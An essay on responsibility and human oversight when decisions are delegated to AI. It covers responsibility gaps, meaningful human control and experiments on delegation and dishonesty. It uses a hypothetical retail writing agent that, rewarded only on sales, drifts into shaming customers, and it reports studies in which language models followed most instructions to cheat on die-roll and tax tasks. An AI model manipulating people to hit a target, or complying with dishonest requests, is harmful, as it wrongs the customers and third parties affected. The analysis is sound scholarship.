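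She thinks people who hand over these decisions also damage their own dignity. Following John Dewey, she holds that people flourish partly by taking responsibility for their society, and may lose this capacity if machines decide for them. She also draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argued that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on someone in the courtroom has a reason to ask whether the law is right.

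Susienka argues that giving everyone an AI judge would not be enough to treat people as equals, because treating everyone the same is different from recognising each of them. She also argues that even if AI systems could one day bear moral weight, they would lack the relationships that give doctors and judges their duties. She is sceptical that letting a person override the system would solve the problem, because she doubts that people would often do so. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they only partly control.

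Susienka's argument explains why it might matter that jurors are people even though nobody can ask them for reasons. But a human decision doesn't guarantee recognition. A judge who gets through sixty cases in a morning may hardly look at the defendants, and a right to a human decision would not change that. Susienka could reply that the judge is failing in a duty that a machine could never fulfil, which seems right but does little to help the defendants.

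Accuracy can also outweigh recognition. Suppose doctors wrongly refuse a treatment to six patients in every hundred, and an AI system wrongly refuses it to two. Insisting on human decisions would deprive four more patients in every hundred of treatment they need, and many patients would surely prefer the system. Susienka allows for such trade-offs, and accepts that some people would rather have an AI judge because human judges have treated them unfairly. She wants the public to decide where people should have a right to a human decision, and suggests that the most likely areas are liberty, health and relationships.

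Most brand and quality decisions fall outside her argument. When the agent decides whether the coat advertisement is pushy, it is judging a text, not a person who is owed recognition. A misleading advertisement may wrong the shopper, but no one at the retailer has made a decision about her in particular. The same is true of fire-safety information on children's nightwear, although the stakes are far higher. A parent wants that information to be right and has little reason to care whether the checker felt the seriousness of the decision.

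The argument comes closer to applying when judgements of a text are used to decide how to treat a person. If the retailer dismisses a copywriter because the agent gave her work low scores, or stops selling a small maker's products because the pages kept failing, someone may lose their livelihood. The retailer also has an existing relationship with both of them. Susienka's list doesn't include work, but her reasons seem to apply, so a manager should examine the case and make the decision personally, not just sign a letter the system drafted.

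Spaulding's point about the people who delegate applies more widely, though with less force. A brand manager who stops grading coat advertisements hasn't given up a central part of her moral life. But how hard a company may press its customers is partly a moral question, and Spaulding's point about laws applies to the brand standard too. Someone who has to reject a good advertisement under the rule "never pushy", or let a manipulative one through, has a reason to ask whether the rule is right. If only the agent applies the rule, the brand manager may stop asking whether it is right.

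## Whether delegation leaves no one responsible, and whether human control prevents it

Suppose the head of the online shop tells the writing agent to raise coat sales and gives it no other instruction. The agent writes several versions of each advertisement, sees which ones sell, and writes more like them. After six weeks, sales are up and most of its advertisements have lines like "Still wearing last year's coat? People notice." Nobody at the shop asked for a shaming tone or expected one. Then a woman who can't afford a new coat writes in to ask who decided to talk to her like that.

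The head of the shop only wanted sales. The engineer connected the agent to the sales figures, as instructed, and the brand manager didn't know that the agent was running without her brand standard. None of the three chose the tone. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is responsible in such cases, and whether keeping people in control would prevent them.

### How learning machines might leave nobody to blame

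Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose between suitable alternatives in light of those facts. With ordinary machines, the operating manual helps determine who meets these conditions. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

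Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn while they work. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors first. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do. Society must either give them up, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

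Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and its choices become less attributable to them as it learns from experience. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it out, as officers do with artillery, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, he would be punished for a decision he did not control. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to be responsible themselves.

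Both arguments seem to fit the shaming advertisements, but they depend on what a person needs to have foreseen. Nobody could have predicted the sentence about last year's coat, but the head of the shop could have predicted that an agent rewarded only for sales might play on customers' insecurities, because sales staff on commission sometimes do. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge about a machine doesn't help in assigning responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But we blame drunk drivers for taking a risk that they know only in general terms. The head of the shop therefore seems to deserve blame for giving the agent a target without limits, even if she doesn't deserve blame for the exact words.

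Sparrow's conclusion also depends on his premise that respect for enemy soldiers requires that someone can be responsible for their deaths. He infers that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible. Few people would accept a similar premise for every hurtful advertisement. Even if the retailer's agent creates a responsibility gap, it doesn't follow that the retailer must stop using it.

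### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow described only one kind of gap and only some of its causes. Bureaucracies and companies have long caused "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to blame any of them. Automated driving adds more contributors, including the car maker, software companies, regulators and all the other drivers whose data trained the system. The table applies their four gaps to the shaming advertisements.

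| Gap | What is missing | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone has an excuse, since nobody predicted the shaming tone |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons to those who ask | Staff can say that the tone sold coats, but not why they thought it acceptable |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its decisions to citizens | Doesn't arise for a private shop, but would if a health service's agent shamed patients |
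| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineer checks whether sales are rising and regards tone as someone else's job |

Moral accountability, as they use the term, is close to answerability because it involves neither a forum nor a penalty. The gap in active responsibility comes first. If someone had thought it was their job to check the tone, the advertisements might never have gone out, and there would be no question of whom to blame.

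Separating the gaps also shows the limits of any single remedy. A tool that showed which earlier advertisements the agent had imitated would help staff answer the woman's letter, but it would not make the engineer care about tone. A law requiring the retailer to pay compensation would not explain why the agent had shamed her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "solutionism" for the hope that new technology or new law will be enough.

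A gap can also be partial. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines one as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories let us assign and how much robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. Perhaps the head of the shop was somewhat careless, the engineer asked slightly too few questions, and the company that supplied the agent gave slightly vague instructions. These small faults may not add up to as much blame as the harm seems to deserve.

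### Arguments that there is no gap

Tigard, who proposed the music app that answers its users' questions, has also argued that technology creates no responsibility gap. He sees holding people responsible as a flexible practice that takes several forms. The woman can't fairly accuse the shop's head of meaning to humiliate her, but she can demand an explanation, criticise the priorities behind the instruction, and expect the company to change it. This shows that people can nearly always respond in some way, but not that the available response is as strong as the wrong deserves.

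People could agree on all the facts about the agent, and on everything the engineer knew and did, and still disagree about whether there was a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors' views and found that those who believe in such gaps think responsibility depends on capacities such as control, regardless of our practices of blame. They found nobody who treated those practices as basic and still believed in gaps.

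Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. One reason to think so is that blame for the shaming tone is appropriate only if somebody deserves it, so if nobody does, nothing is missing. But this problem disappears if a gap is only a case in which blame *seems* due. We then have to decide whether to trust the theory that nobody is to blame or the feeling that someone is.

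Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about control gaps, which arise when an agent has causal control over something without the moral control it should have or imitate. The writing agent controls what thousands of people read about themselves, but its instructions don't make it sensitive to their feelings. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a duty to deal with such gaps. *Artificial agents* lists four ways to close them: making the agent a moral agent, giving people meaningful control, engineering for safety, and social control. The retailer can't do the first, but it could add a filter for shaming language, and an advertising regulator could provide some social control.

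In 2025 the article *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposed dividing the concept into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. On a natural reading of these terms, an epistemic gap is a case in which someone may be responsible but it is hard to know who, and a control misalignment is a case in which the wrong party has control. The retailer would have an epistemic gap if three teams had edited the agent's instructions and nobody had kept a record. It has a control misalignment because the engineer controls what the agent aims at and the brand manager, who has authority over tone, has no control. The new terms describe the retailer's situation more precisely than "responsibility gap" does, and they suggest two remedies, keeping a record of changes and giving the brand manager a say in the agent's instructions. Neither remedy answers the woman's letter,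 because she is asking about something that has already happened.

### Too much responsibility, or a welcome lack of it

Kiener argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm, and so owes a reply to those affected, if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this *strict* answerability because it doesn't require fault. In his main example, from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who took every reasonable care runs over a child through bad luck. Like everyone who drives, he had an obligation to guard against accidents, so the child's parents can demand that he explain what happened, assure them that he was careful, and acknowledge his part in it. Showing that he was careful protects him from blame, but it would not protect him from strict liability.

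Kiener's argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. If I had a reason to take my children to the beach today and didn't, I now have a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's obligation to guard against accidents outlasts the accident and requires him to do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the child's parents. Some philosophers deny that he is answerable, because hitting the child did not reflect any judgement of his. They could say that he owes the parents decency rather than an answer. Kiener accepts that his argument is not a proof, and offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver.

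The head of the shop, the engineer and the supplier all helped to cause the retailer's shaming advertisements, and each arguably had some obligation to guard against humiliating people. Kiener would therefore see an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. But each of the three might wait for the others to reply, and the supplier might say that its obligation covered dangerous advice but not rudeness. The retailer can reduce both problems by deciding beforehand whose job it is to guard against a bad tone.

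The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices. In these choices every option does some wrong, as when a hospital has one organ and two patients who need it. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, however well they chose. Leaving the decision to a machine could spare people some of this burden, and Danaher thinks this can be a good reason to delegate it.

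The retailer faces a minor version of the problem when two small makers both need the last place on its front page before Christmas. Even here, Susienka's argument would suggest that the losing maker is owed a decision made by a person. The case for welcoming a responsibility gap is much weaker for the shaming tone. The agent could have written warm advertisements all along, though it would have made fewer sales, so the gap didn't spare anyone a tragic choice.

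### What meaningful human control requires

An obvious response to all of this is to keep a person in charge. In debates about autonomous weapons, critics objected that putting a person beside a machine achieves little if the machine acts too fast for the person to intervene. People therefore began to demand *meaningful* human control. Robbins thinks that this requires limiting machines to descriptions. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a different account in 2018, which Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains and criticises. It has two conditions:

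- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It has to identify those reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result.
- **Tracing.** At least one person understands what the system can do and also appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

"System" here includes the people, rules and institutions around the software. For a self-driving car, this means the car, its passengers and traffic law. For the retailer, it means the agents, the staff who approve their work and the department that handles complaints.

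The shaming advertisements fail both conditions. They fail tracking because the agent tracked the fact that the advertisements sold coats, but not the reasons against humiliating people. They fail tracing because no one person met both parts of that condition. The engineer understood what the agent could do but didn't feel responsible for its tone, while the brand manager felt responsible for the retailer's tone but didn't understand what the agent could do.

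Neither condition requires a person to approve every output. Wood (2025) argues that responsibility can remain clear even for weapons that select and attack targets without live supervision, if people set operational constraints and targeting parameters beforehand. The retailer could likewise forbid its agent to mention a reader's income, age or body, and make a named person responsible for these limits. These limits would have stopped the agent from mocking people for being poor, though perhaps not for being unfashionable.

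Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, doubts that either condition is easy to meet. Tracking is hard because designers can't know every relevant reason in advance, so the people affected need ways to contest what the system does. Tracing usually relies on who caused an outcome and who knew what, but Kuilman argues that it also needs norms about who ought to be responsible. Suppose the supplier's control panel has a large button marked "maximise sales" and hides the tone settings three menus down. This design encourages the head of the shop to ignore tone but doesn't force her to. To divide responsibility between her and the supplier, we need to know who clicked what and also decide what suppliers owe their customers.

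### When the reasons do not settle the answer

Kozlovski's own objection is that even a system that tracks every relevant reason may not find a best option. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Kozlovski describes cases in which neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Philosophers often test whether such options are equal by improving one slightly. If the careers were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer should decide the matter, but for most people it wouldn't.

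The retailer might have the same difficulty with two coat advertisements, "For the long walk home" and "Your scarf has been asking for a friend". Both are warm and neither is pushy, but the first is tender and the second playful. Improving one word of the first would probably not make it clearly better than the second. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*.

Underdetermination doesn't make every option acceptable. Kozlovski points out that we have no unit for measuring justice, yet we can still say that rejecting immigrants because of their names is less just than using fair and unbiased quotas. Similarly, the brand manager can say that the shaming advertisement is worse than the other two without measuring tone. Underdetermination arises once the agent has ruled out the bad options and several good ones are left, so it doesn't excuse the agent's choice of a shaming tone.

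Kozlovski thinks that such cases are common, but says researchers still need to show this with real examples. Some philosophers think that such cases are merely vague, and a few think that one option is better but we can't know which. For a brand's tone, the practical difficulty would be much the same, since nobody could check whether the agent had found the best answer.

Kozlovski considers three proposals for tracking and finds that none of them deals with the problem:

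- A system could respond only to good reasons, rather than to whatever happens to motivate its user. But good reasons are often what leave the choice open, as they do for the lawyer and clarinettist.
- Designers could set moral boundaries, for example by forbidding a self-driving car to cross lawns except in an emergency. Several acceptable options may still remain within the boundaries.
- A system could rank reasons by how closely they relate to the immediate action, and let more distant reasons overrule nearer ones. In one example, a car lets its owner, Lucy, drive manually because she wants to, but takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction.

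Any of these might have prevented the shaming advertisements. Under the third, the system would have put the more distant reason to treat customers decently ahead of the immediate reason to sell a coat today. But to choose between the tender and the playful advertisement, the system would need to give each reason a number, and Kozlovski objects that this assumes a unit of measurement that may not exist. Kozlovski imagines an army officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages, and finds it absurd to suppose the officer could calculate the ideal punishment.

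The head of the shop treats releasing a bad page as nine times as harmful as withholding a good one, and that ratio is also partly invented. An agent that has to release or withhold pages needs some rule, so using the ratio isn't absurd. But she adopted it as a policy, so she should be ready to defend it as her choice rather than present it as a measurement.

Underdetermination also makes tracing harder, because an explanation can give a reason for a choice without showing why that reason outweighs the reasons for the alternatives. In another of Kozlovski's examples, an AI meal planner chooses a banana over a pear and explains that the banana is creamy. The explanation leaves out why creaminess should count for more than the pear's sweetness. This omission matters little for dessert, but a doctor who has to justify giving an organ to one patient instead of another needs to know what trade-offs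 the system makes. Kozlovski accepts that a simpler explanation may be enough for deciding whether to blame someone, since that depends mainly on whether the decision rested on bad reasons.

Some theorists think that AI systems should make no recommendation in these cases. For the retailer, this could mean sending hundreds of good advertisements to the brand manager only because several were good in different ways. The philosopher Ruth Chang offers an alternative, arguing that when reasons leave a choice open, a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason to choose it. A retailer that commits to being playful in the spring has a reason to be playful in the autumn too. If the agent picks whichever acceptable tone sells best, the retailer may end up with a personality that nobody there has committed to. The brand manager could prevent this by choosing the tone once herself and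 letting the agent pick among advertisements that fit it.

### How long review takes

Suppose the retailer requires the brand manager to approve every advertisement, and the agent writes 1,000 variants for the winter campaign. Reviewing them at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours, or more than two working days. At five seconds each, it would take about 83 minutes.

People read roughly 240 words a minute, so five seconds is just enough to read a 20-word advertisement once. It leaves no time to check a stock figure or imagine how the advertisement would strike someone who can't afford a coat. If the agent writes 1,000 new variants every day, one person can review them all only by spending about five seconds on each. How carefully managers check such work is an empirical question, but even a conscientious manager couldn't spend a minute on each variant, because that would take about 17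 hours a day.

Matthias anticipated this problem when he discussed a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would be useless, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. He argues that supervision can also be impossible when a machine works too fast or has better information than its operator. Sparrow adds that competition makes the problem worse in war, since a weapon that has to wait for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The retailer faces similar but milder pressure from its competitors.

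Carefully reading a random sample is a good way to discover that the agent has adopted a new style, but a poor way to catch every bad advertisement. In an hour, at a minute each, the brand manager can read 60 of the 1,000 variants. If 200 variants are shaming, she can expect to find about 12 and will almost certainly notice the new tone. If only 20 are shaming, there is about a 29% chance that her sample contains none.

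She could instead have software sort all 1,000 variants into 20 groups by style and spend three minutes on each group, which would also take an hour. But then she would be relying on the sorting. If the software labelled the shaming advertisements "playful" and showed her a harmless example, she might approve the whole group. Sparrow raises the same worry about fighter pilots whose computers mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but it is unclear how responsible the pilot is if the marking was wrong.

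### When a signature makes a judgement the signer's own

Suppose the brand manager approves all 1,000 variants in 83 minutes and signs off the campaign. Her signature gives the board someone to question, and it may commit her to answering for the campaign. It can do this even if she has read nothing, just as people are often bound by contracts they haven't read.

Champagne and Tonkens base a reply to Sparrow on this kind of commitment in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They argue that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for what autonomous robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. If the retailer's chief executive did the same for its agents, the woman who complained would have someone powerful to answer her. But accepting responsibility beforehand wouldn't mean the chief executive had judged the advertisement acceptable, or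 had even seen it.

The brand manager's approval counts as her own judgement only if it depends on what she thinks of the advertisement. One way to test this is to ask whether she would have noticed and refused an unacceptable advertisement. By this test, a single signature can express her judgement about some things and not others. Even spending five seconds on each advertisement, she would have stopped one that contained a swear word, so the lack of swearing reflects her judgement. She would not have spotted a false stock figure, so we can't infer from her signature what she thought of the stock claims.

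Kozlovski describes a harder case in which a recruitment executive named Herbert rejects an applicant named April because an accredited system recommended rejecting her. The system is biased against black women, but it gives no reasons, and Herbert justifiably believes it is fair. Kozlovski concludes that it is difficult to blame Herbert for the discrimination, to expect him to justify it or to treat it as a sign of his character. This seems right about blame and character, but April can still ask Herbert why he relied on a system that gave no reasons. On Kiener's account, he owes her an answer because he caused the rejection and anyone who hires people has an obligation to guard against discrimination.

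Even a careful reviewer may not have judged the standard she is using. Walton (2026), an independent author who founded an AI company, argues in the preprint *The Decision No One Authored* that a person can control a decision without being its author. In his example, a system learns from a firm's past hiring records to predict how likely job applicants are to become "high performers", and ranks them accordingly. A recruiter reviews the ranking and can overrule it, but she has never considered what "high performer" means in those records or whether it is the right thing to look for. She controls who gets the job, but the idea of merit she applies came from someone else, or perhaps nobody chose it.

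Walton thinks authorship requires someone to judge what ends a system should serve, what standards its outputs must meet, how people should verify those outputs, whether to act on them, and what final form to stand behind. He also argues that better systems make it easier to skip this judgement, because a good record makes it reasonable to defer to them.

Walton allows different people to make different parts of a judgement, and asks who made each part and with what authority. Requiring every reviewer to work out her own standard would be asking too much. Judges apply statutes they didn't write, and the retailer's copywriter applied the brand manager's standard without being any less responsible for her own work. At the retailer, the head of the shop set the goal of raising sales, but nobody decided what an advertisement had to be like, so the agent treated any advertisement that sold coats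 as a good one. If the brand manager had then reviewed the advertisements only for how well they were likely to sell, she could have spent a minute reading each one and still not have judged whether it was acceptable to shame people.

Requiring a signature can also be unfair to the person who signs, who may become one of the "moral crumple zones" that Yeung warned about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Elish argued that public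 accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to how automation had shaped their situation.

People in this position may still have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. She had neglected her job, but Uber had assigned her to watch a car that usually drove itself, which few people can do attentively for hours. As Kozlovski points out, arbitrarily naming the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition. The person needs suitable training and a system that lets them act on their responsibility.

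The retailer would create a moral crumple zone if it gave a junior assistant 90 minutes to approve the 1,000 variants. She would have about five seconds for each one and no authority to delay the campaign or change the agent's instructions. If the woman's complaint reached the newspapers, the company could say that a member of staff had approved the advertisement, and discipline the assistant. She might deserve criticism for missing a swear word. But the head of the shop should answer for the tone, because she told the agent to optimise only for sales and set the time limit for the review.

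## How delegation changes what people ask for and whom they blame

The head of the online shop could tell the writing agent to raise coat sales without saying how. If she had been writing rules for each line of copy, she would have had to type something like "make people ashamed of last year's coat", and she might well have decided against it. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on whether people ask for worse conduct when they can leave out the details, whether they check a machine's work less carefully, and whom they blame when it goes wrong.

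### Cheating at dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task that appears in hundreds of earlier studies. A participant sees the result of a die roll in private, reports a number, and earns that many cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average and someone who always reports a six earns 60. The sums are small, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices outside the laboratory.

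In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. People in the machine groups gave their instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each of the ten rolls | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
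| A machine trained on examples | Chose a set of example reports that was honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate or report for themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study. The first study is better evidence that how people give instructions changes behaviour, because people who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't.

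Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of asking a machine to cheat. People want the money, but they also want to think of themselves as honest and to have others think so. If they turn a dial towards profit, they never have to state the lie, as they would by writing "if the die shows one, report six", and they can say that the machine worked out the method.

This explanation fits the order of the results, but it doesn't account for the unexpected finding that a fifth of people who would have been honest themselves were willing to write dishonest rules. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the evidence for the explanation comes from participants' behaviour. The dial may also have encouraged cheating, because its five positions between honesty and full profit made it easy to cheat a little. However, the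 main results were the same when the researchers compared the numbers reported and when they changed the labels on the dial.

No participant in the experiment used the dial to instruct a human agent. A sales director who tells staff to hit a target "whatever it takes" also names a goal without a method, and might get the same results. The experiment shows that people cheat more when they can ask vaguely, which is easy to do with a machine. It doesn't show that people expect less honesty from machines than from each other.

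Köbis and colleagues tested that separately by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. In another experiment, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85%. This difference of about two percentage points is small, but it could cost a real tax authority a lot of money.

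The retailer's staff also write to their agent in ordinary language, but "raise coat sales" works more like the dial, because it gives a goal and leaves out the method. However, a shop can sell more coats honestly, for instance with better photographs, whereas the only way to earn more from a given die roll is to misreport it. The head of the shop may therefore have been sincere. The experiment doesn't show how many managers who set sales targets secretly hope for manipulation, but it suggests that those who do will find a target an easy way to ask for it.

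### Whether the agent refuses

A dishonest request does less harm if the agent refuses it. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to language models and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by following them. Nearly all agents of both kinds followed honest instructions. In the die task, people complied with 42% of requests to cheat as much as possible and GPT-4 with 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the tax task, people complied with 26% of such requests and GPT-4 with 61%.

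The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the gap in compliance, because many people still refused when they received instructions written for machines, and the machines still complied with those written for people. The researchers think cheating for somebody else is morally uncomfortable for a human agent but not for software.

They then tried to make the models refuse by adding one of three warnings: that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or simply that misreporting is prohibited. Each warning appeared either in the operator's general instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best, but some cheating usually remained. If the same holds for advertisements, telling the retailer's agent to "be honest with customers" would do less than telling it never to state a stock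 figure that differs from the warehouse's.

The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced, so 93% isn't a reliable estimate for an agent that a retailer might use today. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings, so the study gives no reason to assume that newer models are automatically better. A company would have to test its own agent on the kinds of misconduct it worries about. The results about what people ask for don't depend on the model in the same way, though they could change as delegating becomes a habit.

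People may not want an agent that refuses. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If companies choose the same way, a more honest model could lose customers. However, after trying both kinds of delegation, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

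### Handing over a hard choice

People also delegate moral decisions from which they have nothing to gain. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 5,639 participants faced a choice between two donations. The default donation paid $5 for a mosquito net for one child, and the alternative paid $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, some only to another participant and others only to an AI. The researchers carried out one in ten of the donations.

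In Hüholt and Szech's first experiment, 17% of participants delegated a moral decision when the delegate was an AI, and 6.75% did when it was a person. In the second, which used German and American samples chosen to resemble each country's population, the rates were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people in both experiments decided for themselves. Earlier research had found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, but Hüholt and Szech found that people were more willing to use one when the decision was their own.

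In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% mentioned a better decision and 44% mentioned responsibility, though this group had only 27 people. Participants were reluctant to trust other people with the decision, but the researchers had trained the AI to imitate the choices of participants who decided for themselves. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked.

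People may have sincerely thought that a computer would be good at comparing charities. To test this, the second experiment made the choice hypothetical for about half of the participants. Participants delegated to the AI more often when the money was real (30% against 26%) and to a person less often (16% against 21%). Those who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral ability higher when the money was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). Among those who could delegate only to a person, the rating was 2.47 either way.

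Hüholt and Szech conclude that people raise their opinion of the AI when they need a reason to use it. The difference is small, and people in the hypothetical version only had to say whether they would delegate, without the effort of choosing a charity. But if real money just made people think harder about what AI can do, those with a human delegate should have changed their ratings too, and they didn't.

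Danaher argued for letting machines make tragic choices because this could spare people guilt. Delegators in these experiments reported feeling less responsible, especially when they had used the AI. But if they also persuade themselves that the machine judges better, they lose a reason to check whether it does. If the brand manager dreads choosing between the two small makers who want the last place on the front page, she may sincerely believe that an agent is good at making the choice by the time she hands it over.

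In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied a decision that did affect participants' own money. Each participant had $10 to divide with a stranger and could involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% of participants chose to involve it, and they gave significantly less than the others.

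People chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, so those who already planned to give less may have been drawn to it. But people who generally care more about others were also more likely to use it, so selfish people choosing ChatGPT can't fully explain the result. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that considerate people feel guiltier about keeping the money, so they gain more from a partner who seems to share the responsibility. ChatGPT did only clerical work, yet people who assigned it more responsibility were more likely to use it.

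### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

Some companies now give their AI agents names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. In a preliminary paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its charts. The researchers then invited the managers to take part in an experiment, and analysed results from the 813 who did so and passed an attention check.

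Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. Managers in the same field reviewed the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the description of who had drafted them. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the organisation chart. A third group read the same about "Alex", a recently hired human.

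The researchers scored each review by combining precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall, the share of the errors that the manager flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a document contains 20 errors and a manager flags ten items, seven of them correctly, precision is 0.7, recall is 0.35 and F1 is about 0.47.

Across all 813 managers, labelling the drafts as the work of an AI employee rather than an AI tool made no significant difference to any of the main results. The label mainly affected managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the organisation chart. When these managers thought an AI employee had written the drafts, their average F1 score fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, and the share who asked for a further review rose from 50% to 72%. They also assigned about nine percentage points less of the accountability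 to themselves and eight points more to the AI system.

The label "Alex" caused no similar decline, so the managers were not simply checking a subordinate's work less carefully than their own. Wiles and colleagues suggest that an AI employee seems enough like a colleague to take some of the responsibility, although nobody can discipline it. One manager they interviewed said that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review, but that when it makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

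The extra requests for review were often sensible. Managers earned money for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost money for requesting one if they had caught most of them. With the AI employee label, managers in these organisations more often made the right decision about whether to request a review. Their recall fell from about 37% to 30%, but they seem to have checked less well and passed the work on, rather than wrongly believing it was fine. If a second reviewer also caught 30% of the errors, independently of the first, the two would catch 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 37% for one more careful manager. But this takes two people's time, and if the second reviewer is equally ready to leave things to ALEX-3, both may miss the same errors.

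These results need to be replicated before anyone relies on the exact figures. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in organisations with AI agents on their charts, that is about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The evidence that accountability shifted more in these organisations than elsewhere is also weaker than researchers usually require. The managers were not randomly assigned to their workplaces either, although Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not account for the pattern.

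### When people hold the human more responsible

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, that working with AI makes people hold the human more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which participants read about a two-member team that processes bank loans. An audit finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicates which member caused it. Depending on the version, the human's teammate is either an AI system or another person. Participants then divide the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

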